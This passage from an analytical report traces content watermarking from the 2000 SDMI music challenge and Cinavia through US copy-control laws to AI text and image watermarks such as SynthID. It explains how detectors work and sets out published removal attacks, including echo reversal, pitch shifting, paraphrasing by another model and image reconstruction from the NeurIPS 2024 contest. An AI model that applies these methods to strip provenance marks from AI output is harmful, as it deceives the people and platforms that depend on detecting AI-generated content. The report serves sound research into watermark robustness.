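Entrants had to make a version of the third file that sounded the same but had no detectable watermark. They sent their attempts to an online detector. SDMI did not explain how the watermarks worked or give out any detection software.

Edward Felten's team, nine researchers from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox, began by testing the detector. Felten (2001) told a court in *Declaration of Edward Felten* that they submitted a perfect recording that still had its watermark, and then a poor recording that had none. The detector rejected both, so a file had to have good sound quality and no watermark to be accepted.

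Accounts differ on how much a rejection revealed. The team complained that it couldn't tell whether the watermark had survived or the sound was too poor, according to an FAQ forwarded to a mailing list in Horns's *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge* (2000). But The Register's *How the hack SDMI challenge was run* (2000) describes automatic replies containing a number that probably showed how much of the watermark was gone. Such a number would help an attacker a great deal by showing whether each change removed more of the watermark.

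The $10,000 prize for each technology was to be shared among the people who broke it. To collect the money, winners had to sign an agreement handing over the rights to their attack and promising not to disclose its details. Entrants who turned down the money did not have to sign. Felten's team turned it down because it wanted to publish.

### What the researchers found

Craver, McGregor and colleagues reported defeating all four watermarks. In *Reading Between the Lines*, they describe comparing the first two files to see what each watermark had changed.

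| Watermark | What it did to the music | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| A | added faint echoes | measuring the change in the first song and reversing it in the other |
| B | cut notches near 2,800 and 3,500 Hz | filling the notches with random values |
| C | added short bursts near 1,350 Hz | raising or lowering the pitch by about a quarter tone, or filtering out that band |
| F | not described | shifting the timing back and forth by up to 0.6 milliseconds |

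Watermark A, the most elaborate, added echoes 0.5 to 1.75 milliseconds after the original sound, too soon for a listener to notice, and changed the delay every fiftieth of a second. The attack did not require knowing any of this. For each short stretch of music, a program divided the marked version of the first song by the unmarked version, frequency by frequency, and then divided the second song by the result.

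The researchers worked out the echoes afterwards. Once they knew roughly what to look for, they searched patent records and found a similar scheme owned by a company that had become part of Verance, so the design SDMI had kept secret was at least partly public.

The team had written an attack to undo a distortion in watermark A, and it happened to work on watermark F as well. A second team also reported defeating all four watermarks, two of them with attacks it called "random", according to Webster (2001), in *JulienStern.org*. In this respect, removing a watermark is easier than breaking a cipher, because the attacker only has to damage the hidden message, not read it.

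### The organisers' reply

SDMI said most of its candidates had survived. One vendor had withdrawn its technology early, leaving three watermarks. Salon's *SDMI* (2000) reports that attacks on all three got past the automatic detector, but that SDMI then added two more tests. Expert listeners, known as "golden ears", judged the sound quality, and each attack had to work again on three other songs.

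The attack on Verance's watermark failed the listening test by two votes to one. The attack on a watermark from another company, Blue Spike, failed on one or two of the three songs. In the end SDMI paid two entrants $5,000 each for defeating the same technology, according to HITS Daily Double. (Chiariglione later remembered two broken technologies.)

Felten's team answered that SDMI was deciding who qualified for a prize, not whether pirates could defeat the watermarks. *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (BetaNews, 2000) quotes the team as standing by its results. The researchers had refused to take part in the repeat test because they thought it was badly designed and they would learn nothing from it. Felten offered instead to attack new songs under the original conditions, but SDMI declined.

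SDMI had a point about sound quality, because anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the music. Craver and colleagues admit that their attacks might not have satisfied the golden ears in every case. But a two-to-one vote among experts is a thin margin for a system aimed at people who were happy with MP3s. An insider quoted by The Register said that attacks on all four watermarks had passed a preliminary listening test, which required the altered music to sound better than a low-quality 64 kbps MP3. The repeat test was also stricter than piracy requires, because a pirate can adjust the attack for each song.

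The contest was harder than real piracy in other ways too. Anyone who bought an SDMI player could have experimented with a private detector for years, while contestants had only a website for three weeks. On the other hand, a pirate might not have had a clean copy of a new song to compare with the marked one. Reissues would probably have solved that problem, since pirates who owned the original CD of an old album could have compared it with a watermarked reissue.

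Overall, the researchers' conclusion that the watermarks would not have lasted seems right, even if SDMI correctly applied its own rules for the prize.

### The threat over publication

The team planned to present its paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001. On April 9, Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and SDMI's secretary, warned Felten in a letter that publishing could lead to action under the DMCA, the US law against circumvention (Oppenheim 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*). He urged the team to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed.

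Oppenheim's best argument was that Verance's watermark was already in commercial use, including on DVD-Audio discs, so publishing a way to remove it could expose music that labels had already released. However, the contest's terms let entrants keep their rights if they gave up the prize, and the paper's main finding was that the industry was about to rely on weak protection.

Verance asked for 25 changes, which Felten said would have removed almost all the technical detail. The team withdrew the paper. A few hours later, Oppenheim announced that SDMI had never intended to sue. By then somebody had leaked a draft onto the web.

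The researchers went to court to establish their right to publish. The RIAA told the judge that the case was unnecessary because it had repeatedly said it would not sue (RIAA 2001). The researchers presented the paper in Washington that August. They had left computer code out of the first version to reduce the legal risk, but they added it after they were threatened anyway, which made the paper a more useful guide for anyone who wanted to remove the watermarks.

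The court dismissed the case in November 2001. The team did not appeal, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), because the government and the industry had given assurances that they would not threaten such research again. The dispute delayed the paper by less than four months, but Felten said it had taken up nearly all his working time. Other researchers may well have decided that commercial watermarks were not worth the trouble.

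### Why SDMI stopped

SDMI suspended its search for a second check in May 2001, before the paper came out. TWICE reports that a decision required near-unanimous agreement, and that no combination of technologies suited everyone. Some music companies had already adopted rival DRM systems. Chiariglione, who had left by then, says instead that the search failed because expert listeners could hear every candidate.

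The attacks probably contributed to the deadlock but don't seem to have been decisive, since after the contest SDMI was still considering even the technology it admitted was broken. Getting so many companies with different interests to agree on one watermark may have been the harder problem.

Verance's first watermark remained the standard, and more than 40 companies had licensed it, according to Stereophile's *Verance Reconfirmed as SDMI Standard*. In SDMI's portable players, the watermark was meant to alert owners of older software that they needed to upgrade before they could copy a protected song, but the upgrade never came.

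### Cinavia

Verance had more success with films. Its Cinavia watermark is a faint signal in the soundtrack. The body that licenses AACS, the encryption on Blu-ray discs, made detecting this signal a condition of the licence. The rule covered players that manufacturers submitted for approval after February 1, 2012, according to *Cinavia DRM* (Ganesh T S, 2012), an article on the technology site AnandTech. Some older players gained a detector through software updates.

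Cinavia targets the analogue hole by placing its signal within the range of human hearing, so a camcorder in a cinema records the signal along with the soundtrack. The signal carries only about three bits of information every 15 seconds and repeats them throughout the film. The detector can combine many weak traces of the signal, so coughing and a cheap microphone don't hide it. Verance has not published the full design, but Ganesh T S thought it probably resembled the company's earlier echo-based watermarks.

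What a player does depends on which version of the mark it finds:

- Soundtracks made for cinemas carry a mark that permits playback only on professional equipment. A home player that detects it stops the film.
- Soundtracks on Blu-ray discs carry a mark that should always come with AACS encryption. If the player finds the mark without the encryption, it mutes the sound and displays a message.

Home videos normally have neither mark, so they play as usual. Two further messages apply to recorders, which stop copying.

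Ganesh T S tried three pirated or copied files on a PlayStation 3. The player muted a copy of one Blu-ray film within a minute and a copy of another after more than 20 minutes. It stopped the third file within seconds. That file was a clip of *The Wolfman* recorded in a cinema, probably through a microphone, with very noisy sound. The test was small, but the watermark survived the cinema recording, which was a hard case.

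### How Cinavia held up

Cinavia lasted much longer than SDMI's candidates, which had survived three weeks at most under conditions that were easier for the defender. Felten's ranking on Freedom to Tinker would still put Cinavia among the weaker designs, because anyone could buy a player and use it as a detector.

The first widely used workarounds appeared in early 2013, when programs such as AnyDVD exploited faults in Blu-ray software to stop it reacting to the watermark. In August 2013 the makers of another program, DVD-Ranger, published a way to remove the watermark itself. Their software located the signal as a player does, cut out those parts of the sound, then tried to fill the audible gaps. A method from 2014 reportedly made the mark unreadable by lowering the pitch by 13%, which viewers could easily hear. This was a shift of more than two semitones, almost five times the one that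 defeated SDMI's watermark C.

The player's slow response may have helped Cinavia last, because an attacker who has to wait 20 minutes for each result can make only 72 attempts a day on one machine. But Cinavia may also have lasted because few pirates needed to remove it.

### Players that never check

Only companies that wanted an AACS licence had to include the detector. VLC, a free video player for computers, didn't have one, and neither did the media players that sold for about $40. Someone who downloaded a pirated film could watch it on either despite the watermark.

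As with DVDs, the studios had power over manufacturers because they controlled the decryption keys. A pirated file is already decrypted, so a device can play it without a key from the studios. The rule therefore bound the makers of Blu-ray players, but the people it was aimed at could play pirated files on other devices.

Shops could keep selling older licensed players that lacked the Cinavia detector. Industry insiders told Ganesh T S that certification tests wouldn't cover Cinavia for another eight to 12 months, and that they expected some new players to pass without the detector in the meantime.

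Cinavia, an audio watermark used in films, survives copying, but it had no effect on a laptop running VLC because VLC doesn't check for it. Surviving copying is also the technical problem people worry about most with AI watermarks. An AI watermark that survives a screenshot will still be useless to someone whose messaging app doesn't check for it.

### Did Cinavia reduce copying?

Detectors spread with each new generation of Blu-ray players, but the watermark was less common. In 2012 only some Blu-ray films and cinema releases carried it. Cost may be one reason, since studios paid $50 for each soundtrack and four cents for each disc. There seem to be no published figures on what share of films used it in later years.

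Nobody seems to have measured the watermark's effect on piracy either. Researchers could have compared films with and without it, as Volckmann compared cracked and uncracked games, although studios may have protected the films they expected people to pirate most.

Ganesh T S judged Cinavia nearly useless because piracy had moved from discs to files. He argued that the watermark reliably caught only people who had unknowingly bought counterfeit Blu-ray discs. This is one journalist's reasoning rather than a measurement, but it is probably right about people determined to pirate films.

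It may underestimate the effect on everyone else. So many PlayStation 3 owners complained about Cinavia that websites appeared on how to get around it, which suggests it was getting in their way. Some of them presumably gave up and paid for the film. Others had already paid, but Cinavia muted their backups too because it can't distinguish a copy someone made of their own disc from a pirated one.

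### Watermarks that only the studio reads

Studios also use forensic watermarks, which help trace leaks but don't stop anyone from playing a film. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* explains that Cinavia is added to the soundtrack during post-production, whereas forensic marks are added when a cinema shows the film. Each cinema's showings can therefore carry a different mark. If a recording appears online, the studio can read the mark to identify the cinema.

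A similar system for Blu-ray, NexGuard, uses code on the disc to add invisible information about the player to the picture. The studio can then make later discs unplayable on that player.

Because the studio keeps the detector to itself, pirates can't check whether they have removed the mark. They can blur the picture or distort the sound, but they have to guess when to stop.

Forensic marks have their own limits. A pirate with recordings from two cinemas can compare them to look for the marks. The studio learns about a leak only after it has happened, and the mark may lead to a cinema but not to the person in an audience of 300 who made the recording. Studios have little reason to publish how often they catch someone, so it is hard to say how well the method works.

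A watermark that the studio itself checks avoids the problem that made Cinavia ineffective, because it doesn't matter what people use to watch the pirated copy. The studio does the checking because it wants the information.

SDMI and Cinavia suggest that good AI watermarks will survive ordinary copying but achieve little where people view content in apps that don't check for them. Watermarks should also last longer if providers keep the detectors private, although the public will then find them less useful.

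## Laws that made recorders and televisions obey copy-control signals

The Cinavia rule bound only companies that needed a licence to play Blu-ray discs, but a law can also bind manufacturers that don't need one. Between 1992 and 2003 the United States adopted legal copy-control requirements for digital audio recorders, analogue video recorders and digital televisions.

### Copies of copies

When digital audio recorders went on sale to consumers, record companies feared that a single disc could supply an endless chain of near-perfect copies. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 therefore required every digital audio recorder to include the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent.

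The system relies on a code, carried with the music, that indicates whether the music is under copyright and whether this version is an original or a copy. A recorder will copy a copyrighted original but labels the result as a copy, and a recorder that detects this label will not copy it. Someone could therefore make 50 digital copies of a CD, but nobody could use those copies to make more digital copies.

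The Act required manufacturers to pay royalties on each recorder, but it also protected people from copyright lawsuits over music they copied for private use. It did not apply to computer makers, because it covered only machines whose recording function was mainly for copying music.

### The Rio

In 1998 the RIAA sued Diamond Multimedia, the maker of the Rio, a portable MP3 player that could get music only from a computer. The RIAA argued that the Rio was a digital audio recorder and had to obey the copy code.

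An appeals court disagreed. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) reasoned that the Act covered a recorder only if it could copy a "digital musical recording", either directly or from a transmission such as a radio broadcast. The Act defined that term as an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them, such as a CD. The Rio could copy only from a hard drive, which didn't qualify because it also contains word processors and other programs.

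The lower court had worried that this reading would make the law ineffective, since any recorder could escape it by passing music through a computer first. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true but thought the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". Diamond produced an affidavit from a participant in the negotiations, who described the computer exclusion as part of a bargain without which the computer industry would have fought the bill. Diamond had an obvious interest in that account, but a 1992 Senate report also said that a typical personal computer would not count as a recorder.

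Adding the copy code to the Rio would have achieved nothing anyway, because MP3 files generally carried no code and the system's rules required recorders to treat music without one as an original.

The computer exclusion probably looked harmless in 1992, when a song took hours to download and the music on one CD would have filled hundreds of floppy disks. By 1999, compression and faster connections had made it common to copy music on a computer. The law is still in force, but it doesn't apply to the machines most people went on to use.

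### The video recorder rule

The 1998 copyright act that banned circumvention tools also required analogue video cassette recorders to respond to Macrovision's copy-control technology (section 1201(k)). This was an exception, as the act did not generally require manufacturers to make their products respond to any particular protection measure.

A video recorder automatically adjusts its recording level to the strength of the incoming signal. Macrovision's technology adds pulses to a part of the signal that a television doesn't display. The recorder responds as if the signal were stronger and turns the level down, so the copy comes out dark or flickering while the original looks normal on screen.

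Under the U.S. Code (2011), a recorder complies if it refuses to record a protected film or makes a recording that is visibly degraded on playback. Manufacturers had 18 months to prepare. The rule exempts professional recorders, second-hand recorders and anything a camcorder records through its lens. It also exempted recorders in the declining Beta format until annual US sales reached 1,000.

This rule was easy to apply because the technology already existed, the statute named it, and an inspector could test a recorder with one protected tape. Recorders were also sealed hardware from a limited number of manufacturers, and few owners would have opened one to change how it handled the signal.

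The studios wanted to protect films they sold on tape or through pay-per-view. Without a law, a manufacturer could have attracted customers by selling a recorder that ignored the signal. Viewers and device makers worried that studios would use the signal to stop people from recording ordinary television. To prevent this, the statute barred the signal's use on free broadcasts, which probably made the rule much easier to accept.

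Section 1201(k) was weak because it covered only video cassette recorders. By 2002, a card costing about $40 let an ordinary computer record analogue television with no loss of quality that a typical viewer would notice, according to von Lohmann, Doctorow and Schoen (2002), in *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*. The section did not cover the card. Viewers then moved to DVDs and hard-disk recorders. The section is still law, but it applies to hardly any new machines.

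### The bill to cover nearly every device

In 2002 Senator Fritz Hollings proposed a much broader law, the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act. It would have required nearly every device that handles digital media to detect copyright marks and protect the marked works.

Computer and electronics makers objected that nobody had a workable way to do this, particularly on computers. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Implications of the Broadcast Flag* (2003), they also expected any solution to be expensive and thought people might easily defeat the marks. Congress never passed the bill, and the film industry turned to a narrower proposal for digital television.

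### How the broadcast flag worked

US stations broadcast digital television without encryption so that anyone with a receiver could watch. The studios feared that viewers would put perfect copies on the internet. Encryption would have been more secure, but existing digital sets would have needed an extra box to show the broadcasts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, also considered watermarks but judged them too immature.

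Instead, the FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) adopted the broadcast flag, a few bits of data that a station could add to a programme. From July 1, 2005, every new device that received digital broadcasts would have had to look for the flag and restrict what happened to a flagged programme:

- The device could send the programme to an analogue output, such as the connection to an older television.
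- It could use a digital output only with an approved protection technology, although a computer could send a lower-resolution picture to a monitor without one.
- It could make digital recordings only by an approved method or in a form tied to that device.

The FCC's rules still let people record programmes for themselves, because the aim was to stop mass redistribution. Manufacturers could not avoid the rules by building devices that never checked for the flag, because a device had to protect any programme it hadn't checked. The FCC did not require stations to use the flag, because it expected them to want to.

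### The case for the flag and the case against it

The studios sold the same film several times, in cinemas, on disc and on television in different countries, so a free copy online threatened the later sales. They said that without protection they would keep their best programmes for pay television. They also predicted that within a few years people would be able to download a high-definition film faster than they could watch it.

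Von Lohmann and colleagues thought the danger was remote. A two-hour high-definition film took up about 17.5 gigabytes and needed at least 40 hours to download on a typical home connection, and they did not expect home connections to get much faster. The studios were right that speeds would rise. At 100 megabits per second, the same download takes about 23 minutes.

The engineering objection has held up better. The flag was only a label on an unencrypted signal, so a receiver could ignore it and still work. All existing receivers would have ignored it, and anyone could have made a new digital copy from a compliant set's analogue output. One copy would have been enough to supply the internet, as Biddle and colleagues had argued about copy protection in general. The FCC admitted that the flag had holes but considered it a useful "speed bump" for most viewers, and pointed out that DVDs had kept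 selling after DeCSS.

Librarians worried that the flag would block lawful uses. North Carolina State University's library, for example, put short clips of a Univision talk show online, behind a password, for students taking a Spanish course remotely. The FCC answered that its order left copyright law and its exceptions unchanged, but those exceptions would have been little help to a librarian whose equipment could not send the clip. Two of the five commissioners also objected that stations could flag material already in the public domain.

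Device makers were divided. The Consumer Electronics Association said it could accept a flag that didn't interfere with home copying, and Zenith expected the cost to be very small. Philips argued that the FCC had no power to impose the rules.

### Tamper resistance and open-source receivers

A flag is useless if a television's owner can easily switch off the part that reads it. The studios wanted devices that could withstand experts, but the FCC required only protection that "an ordinary user using generally-available tools" could not defeat. It reasoned in part that someone who altered a television would disable the flag only on that set.

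But the FCC's list of generally available tools included debuggers and decompilers, which programmers use to examine how software works, as well as screwdrivers and soldering irons.

An open-source receiver probably could not have met this standard. GNU Radio, for instance, is free software that does much of a radio's work on an ordinary computer, and it could receive digital television. TV Technology's *The Impact of the FCC's Broadcast Flag on Demodulation* concluded that GNU Radio would fall under the rules if it recorded the digital broadcast on a hard disk. Its developers could have added a check for the flag, but users could have removed it, as they could have removed a banknote detector from GIMP.

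Even if ordinary users didn't edit source code, they could have installed an altered version once one programmer had published it. The rule excluded tools made specifically for circumvention from its list, so a developer might have argued that the altered version didn't count. But volunteers would have had to take the legal risk of relying on that argument for a program they gave away.

The FCC also tried to control the supply of parts. A company that made demodulators, the components that turn a broadcast signal into data, could sell them only in compliant products or to buyers who promised in writing to follow the rules. That might have worked for television factories, but GNU Radio did the demodulator's job in software.

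EFF asked the FCC to exempt software receivers. The FCC declined because it thought leaving out computers would create arbitrary distinctions and undermine the system. The Rio case suggests this concern was justified. The FCC asked for further comments on open-source software but left the rule in place, so developers still didn't know whether they could lawfully distribute their programs after July 2005.

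### The court's decision

Nine library and consumer groups challenged the rules. A federal appeals court struck them down on May 6, 2005, eight weeks before they were due to apply. FindLaw's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* reproduces Judge Harry Edwards's opinion.

Congress had given the FCC power over communication by radio and wire, including equipment "incidental to" a transmission. The FCC argued that this power covered televisions. The court held that it covered them only while they were receiving a broadcast, but the flag controlled what a device did with a programme afterwards.

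Edwards also pointed to earlier laws about receivers. In 1962, for example, Congress authorised the FCC to require televisions that could adequately receive all channels. Congress would not have needed to do this if the FCC could already regulate receivers as it liked. The FCC acknowledged that it had never used its general powers this way in the 70 years since Congress passed the Communications Act.

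The court did not rule on whether the flag conflicted with copyright law or was sensible policy. Congress could have revived the flag by giving the FCC the authority it lacked, but never did.

The studios' threat to withhold programmes proved weak. Half of the 20 most popular prime-time shows were already on digital television in 2002, according to von Lohmann and colleagues. US stations finished switching to digital in 2009 without the flag, and the networks kept broadcasting popular programmes for free.

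### Comparing the mandates

| | Audio recorders, 1992 | Video recorders, 1998 | Broadcast flag, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Digital audio recorders | Analogue video cassette recorders | Devices that receive digital broadcasts, including computers |
| Main exemptions | Computers | Professional and used recorders, camera recordings | Devices made before July 2005 |
| Test for compliance | Does it refuse to copy a copy? | Does it refuse to copy a protected tape, or spoil the copy? | Does it restrict flagged programmes, and could an ordinary user defeat this? |
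| Lifespan | Still law, but MP3 players escaped it by 1999 | Still law, but the machines are nearly gone | Struck down before it took effect |

The audio and video recorder rules were easier to enforce because they applied to machines with one main purpose, and an inspector could check what each one did as it left the factory. The flag rules also required a judgement about what a device's owner might do to it later. That is much harder to test, and it makes modifiable software a problem even if the software obeys the flag when released.

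The judges objected only to who had made the flag rule, so its defeat isn't evidence that a broad mandate can't survive in court. The failure of the 2002 bill is a better guide to the politics, because it shows how much opposition lawmakers can expect when they try to cover general-purpose computers.

Lawmakers who require AI marking face a similar choice about open-weight models, but exempting them might do less damage. A single receiver that ignored the flag could have supplied everyone with an unprotected copy of a programme. An AI model without a watermark adds unmarked pictures but doesn't remove the marks from pictures made by other models. People who want to deceive others could still choose the model without a watermark, though.

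Based on these three mandates, we expect that rules exempting modifiable software will be easier to pass and enforce, but that the exempt software will become the main way around them as it gets better and easier to use. We expect rules with no exemption to be hard to apply to open-source developers without effectively banning some of their software.

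## How AI watermarks work and how they withstand removal and forgery

AI developers hide a text watermark in the choice of words, because someone who copies a paragraph from a chatbot into an email copies only the words. A marker that travelled alongside the text, as the broadcast flag did with its content, would be lost.

### A pattern in the choice of words

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and readers won't care which.

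The watermark replaces the ordinary random number generator with one that depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. The model still picks "overcast" after some phrases and "grey" after others, so readers notice nothing. But anyone with the key can check whether the word choices in a finished text fit it. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves would seem random to the players, but someone who saw them all afterwards could work out where they came from.

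The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed this approach in 2022 while working at OpenAI, and described it that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. OpenAI could instead have stored everything its model wrote and searched those records, but Aaronson worried that the searches might reveal how other people were using the model. A prototype gave a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens.

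Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it chooses each word in a small knockout tournament:

1. The model draws several candidates according to its usual probabilities, so a likely word may enter more than once.
2. The key and the previous four words give each candidate a string of random-looking zeros and ones.
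3. The candidates meet in pairs. The first digit decides the first round, the second digit decides the second round, and so on. A one beats a zero, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The last candidate left goes into the text.

The winners tend to have more ones than chance would produce. To check a text, the detector recalculates the digits for each word and averages them. Raschka explains in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* that checking takes little compute because it requires the key but not the model or the original prompt.

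To test whether the watermark made answers worse, Google sent a random share of live questions to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and an equal share to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked version but were small enough to be chance. Raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side saw no difference.

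This is good evidence that users don't notice the watermark. But each user rates one answer at a time, so the ratings would not reveal a loss of variety between answers. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the version they tested reduces that variety somewhat.

### Counting favoured words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier scheme whose statistics are easier to follow. For each word, the scheme uses the preceding word to make a new random split of the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the model more likely to choose from the favoured half. A person who writes without knowing the rule should use favoured words about half the time.

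In 200 words, we would therefore expect about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. The detector's score is the number of standard deviations above that expectation:

score = (favoured words − 100) / √50

A text with 130 favoured words scores 4.2, which about one unmarked text in 100,000 would reach by chance. If editing leaves only 112 favoured words, the score falls to 1.7. About one unmarked text in 20 would score that high, so a score of 1.7 is very weak evidence of a watermark.

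| Favoured words out of 200 | Score | Chance in an unmarked text | False alarms in 100 million human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 1.7 | about 1 in 20 | about 5 million |
| 130 | 4.2 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| 140 | 5.7 | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 |

A threshold of 130 favoured words might suit a newspaper checking one suspicious letter. A platform that used it to check 100 million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 1,000, so it would need a stricter threshold. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a teacher who penalizes a student only if the odds of a coincidence are below one in a billion. A 200-word essay would need about 143 favoured words to meet that standard.

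A detector with a strict threshold still misses few marked texts when the watermark is strong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 marked texts of 200 tokens each, with an average of 159.5 favoured tokens per text. With a threshold score of 4, the detector found 98.4% of the texts.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. If 26 of 40 words are favoured, the proportion is the same as 130 of 200, but the score is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 25 would score at least that high. A text of 15 words can't reach a score of 4 even if every word is favoured.

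These odds assume that each word is independent, which isn't true when a writer repeats a phrase. If "Obama" happens to be a favoured word after "Barack", a biography that uses the full name 50 times will contain 50 favoured words because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Text with little room for a mark

A text watermark depends on the model having several suitable words to choose from, and some text offers few such choices. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right word is "Mathematica". Code also has to be exact, so Anthropic expects less watermarking there than in ordinary prose, except in places such as comments, where the wording is free. Most of the watermarked texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed offered few word choices, typically because the model was reciting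 memorised text.

When Claude only corrects a person's grammar, the watermark can appear only in the corrections, which may be too few for a detector to find it. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

The reliability of a text watermark can also depend on the settings that control how a model picks words. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from six older Claude models may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes those settings.

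### Editing and rewriting

Light editing does little damage to the watermark. Suppose a marked text has 160 favoured words out of 200 and an editor replaces 40 words without knowing the rule. Each replacement can disturb two choices, the word itself and the one after it, because each word helps determine which words are favoured next. At least 120 choices remain untouched, and about 96 of those should still be favoured, along with about 40 of the 80 disturbed ones. The edited text therefore has about 136 favoured words and a score of 5.1.

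If the editor replaces half the words at random, the score falls to about 2. SynthID-Text is more sensitive to each change because its choices depend on the previous four words, but each surviving word also provides more evidence.

Another AI model can completely rewrite a text in seconds. Aaronson said in 2022 that the watermark would not survive a paraphrase by another AI, and Dathathri and colleagues list paraphrasing among the weaknesses of SynthID-Text. Anthropic says that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark, but questions whether the result still counts as AI-generated. That is a fair question if a person did the rewriting, but text rewritten by another model is still AI-generated.

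Raschka expects people to run Claude's text through a smaller model on their own computers and thinks this will usually make it slightly worse, which may not matter to a student who wants a passing grade.

### The impossibility theorem

Could a better watermark survive rewriting? Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that none can if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is still as good as the original.
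- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, when repeated, lead efficiently from one good answer to practically any other.

The attacker keeps making changes and rejects any that lower the quality. Eventually the answer has almost no connection to the one the model wrote. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of all possible good answers, so the attacker will almost certainly end up with one it doesn't flag. The attacker doesn't need the key or the detector, or even to know which watermarking method was used.

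The final answer must be as good as the original but can differ in meaning, so an essay that makes different points and earns the same grade counts as a success. This standard suits someone cheating on homework better than someone who needs a press release about a particular merger.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three text watermarks. It cut the average score on the half-vocabulary scheme from 6.2 to 1.6. When they used GPT-4 to compare the texts before and after the attack, the comparison favored the originals only slightly.

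The theorem rules out what Zhang and colleagues call a strong watermark, one that nobody can remove without badly damaging the content. A weak watermark, which survives copying and a limited amount of editing, is still possible. It can make cheating and misinformation less convenient and help developers keep AI text out of the training data for new models.

Two years later, *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. The researchers attacked texts, each with one of three watermarks, by making up to 1,000 changes to each text. If the second assumption held, the changed text would lose all trace of its starting point. But AI judges identified which of two original answers a text came from in all 4,555 tests.

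The first assumption held up only slightly better. Harel-Canada and colleagues asked people whether changes had made a text worse, then tested how well AI systems could predict their answers. The best system scored about 77%, so mistakes could easily build up over hundreds of changes. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but the success rate fell to about 10% when people checked the results for quality.

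The theorem's proof is undisputed, but these experiments show that its assumptions failed for the attacks and models available in early 2025. Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to meet as AI improved, so the 10% figure may already be out of date. Both papers consider an attacker whose model is much weaker than the watermarked one. Someone with an equally good unmarked model has no reason to remove a watermark, because that model can write the whole text.

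### Watermarks in pictures

Pictures have more room for a mark, because a program can change millions of pixels slightly without anyone noticing. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which one neural network adds a faint pattern to the finished picture and another looks for it later. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. Other designs add the pattern earlier, for instance by arranging the random noise from which an image generator develops a picture.

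Gowal and colleagues distinguish robustness, which means surviving everyday changes such as compression, from security, which means resisting deliberate attacks. They consider perfect security impossible and try to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

### Contests and tests of removal

The best-known public test of watermark security was "Erasing the Invisible", a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a major AI research conference. Contestants had to remove invisible watermarks from pictures without spoiling them. Each of the two tracks had 300 marked pictures. Contestants knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used in one track and knew nothing about the methods in the other. They received no unmarked copy for comparison, unlike entrants in the music industry's challenge of 2000.

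The organisers set their detector so that it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unmarked pictures, then measured what share of the attacked pictures it still flagged. They also combined eight measures of image quality into a damage score. Teams could check their results up to five times a day.

| Track | Marks removed by the winner | Winner's damage score | Damage scores of second and third place |
|---|---|---|---|
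| Method known | 96.3% | 0.153 | 0.176 and 0.222 |
| Method unknown | 95.7% | 0.136 | 0.158 and 0.177 |

*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same team won both tracks. The team mostly used AI models to reconstruct each picture, which loses the faint pattern but keeps what people can see. Repairing the colours afterwards improved the quality but let the detector find slightly more of the marks. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that another team, which finished fifth of 65, removed one type of watermark from all 150 pictures that carried it.

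Keeping the method secret gave almost no protection, since the winners did about as well without knowing the method. However, these were research watermarks, and a company might use something stronger. There is less evidence about commercial systems, but in a test on 20 pictures, *MarkNull* (2026) found that SynthID-Image withstood a simpler attack and failed against more advanced ones.

The largest comparison so far is *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), which tried 34 kinds of attack on 32 watermarks and processed 2.8 million pictures. Some watermarks that survived ordinary distortion were highly vulnerable to a second watermark added on top. This could happen without an attacker if someone makes a picture with one company's generator and retouches it with another's, because the second company's mark may damage the first. The picture would still carry an AI mark, but a person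 with only the first company's detector would miss it.

Removing a watermark can leave detectable traces. *RemTraceNet* (2026) trained software to recognise those left by 23 removal methods. Given 100 examples of a method's output, the software caught 83% to 88% of attacked pictures on average and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

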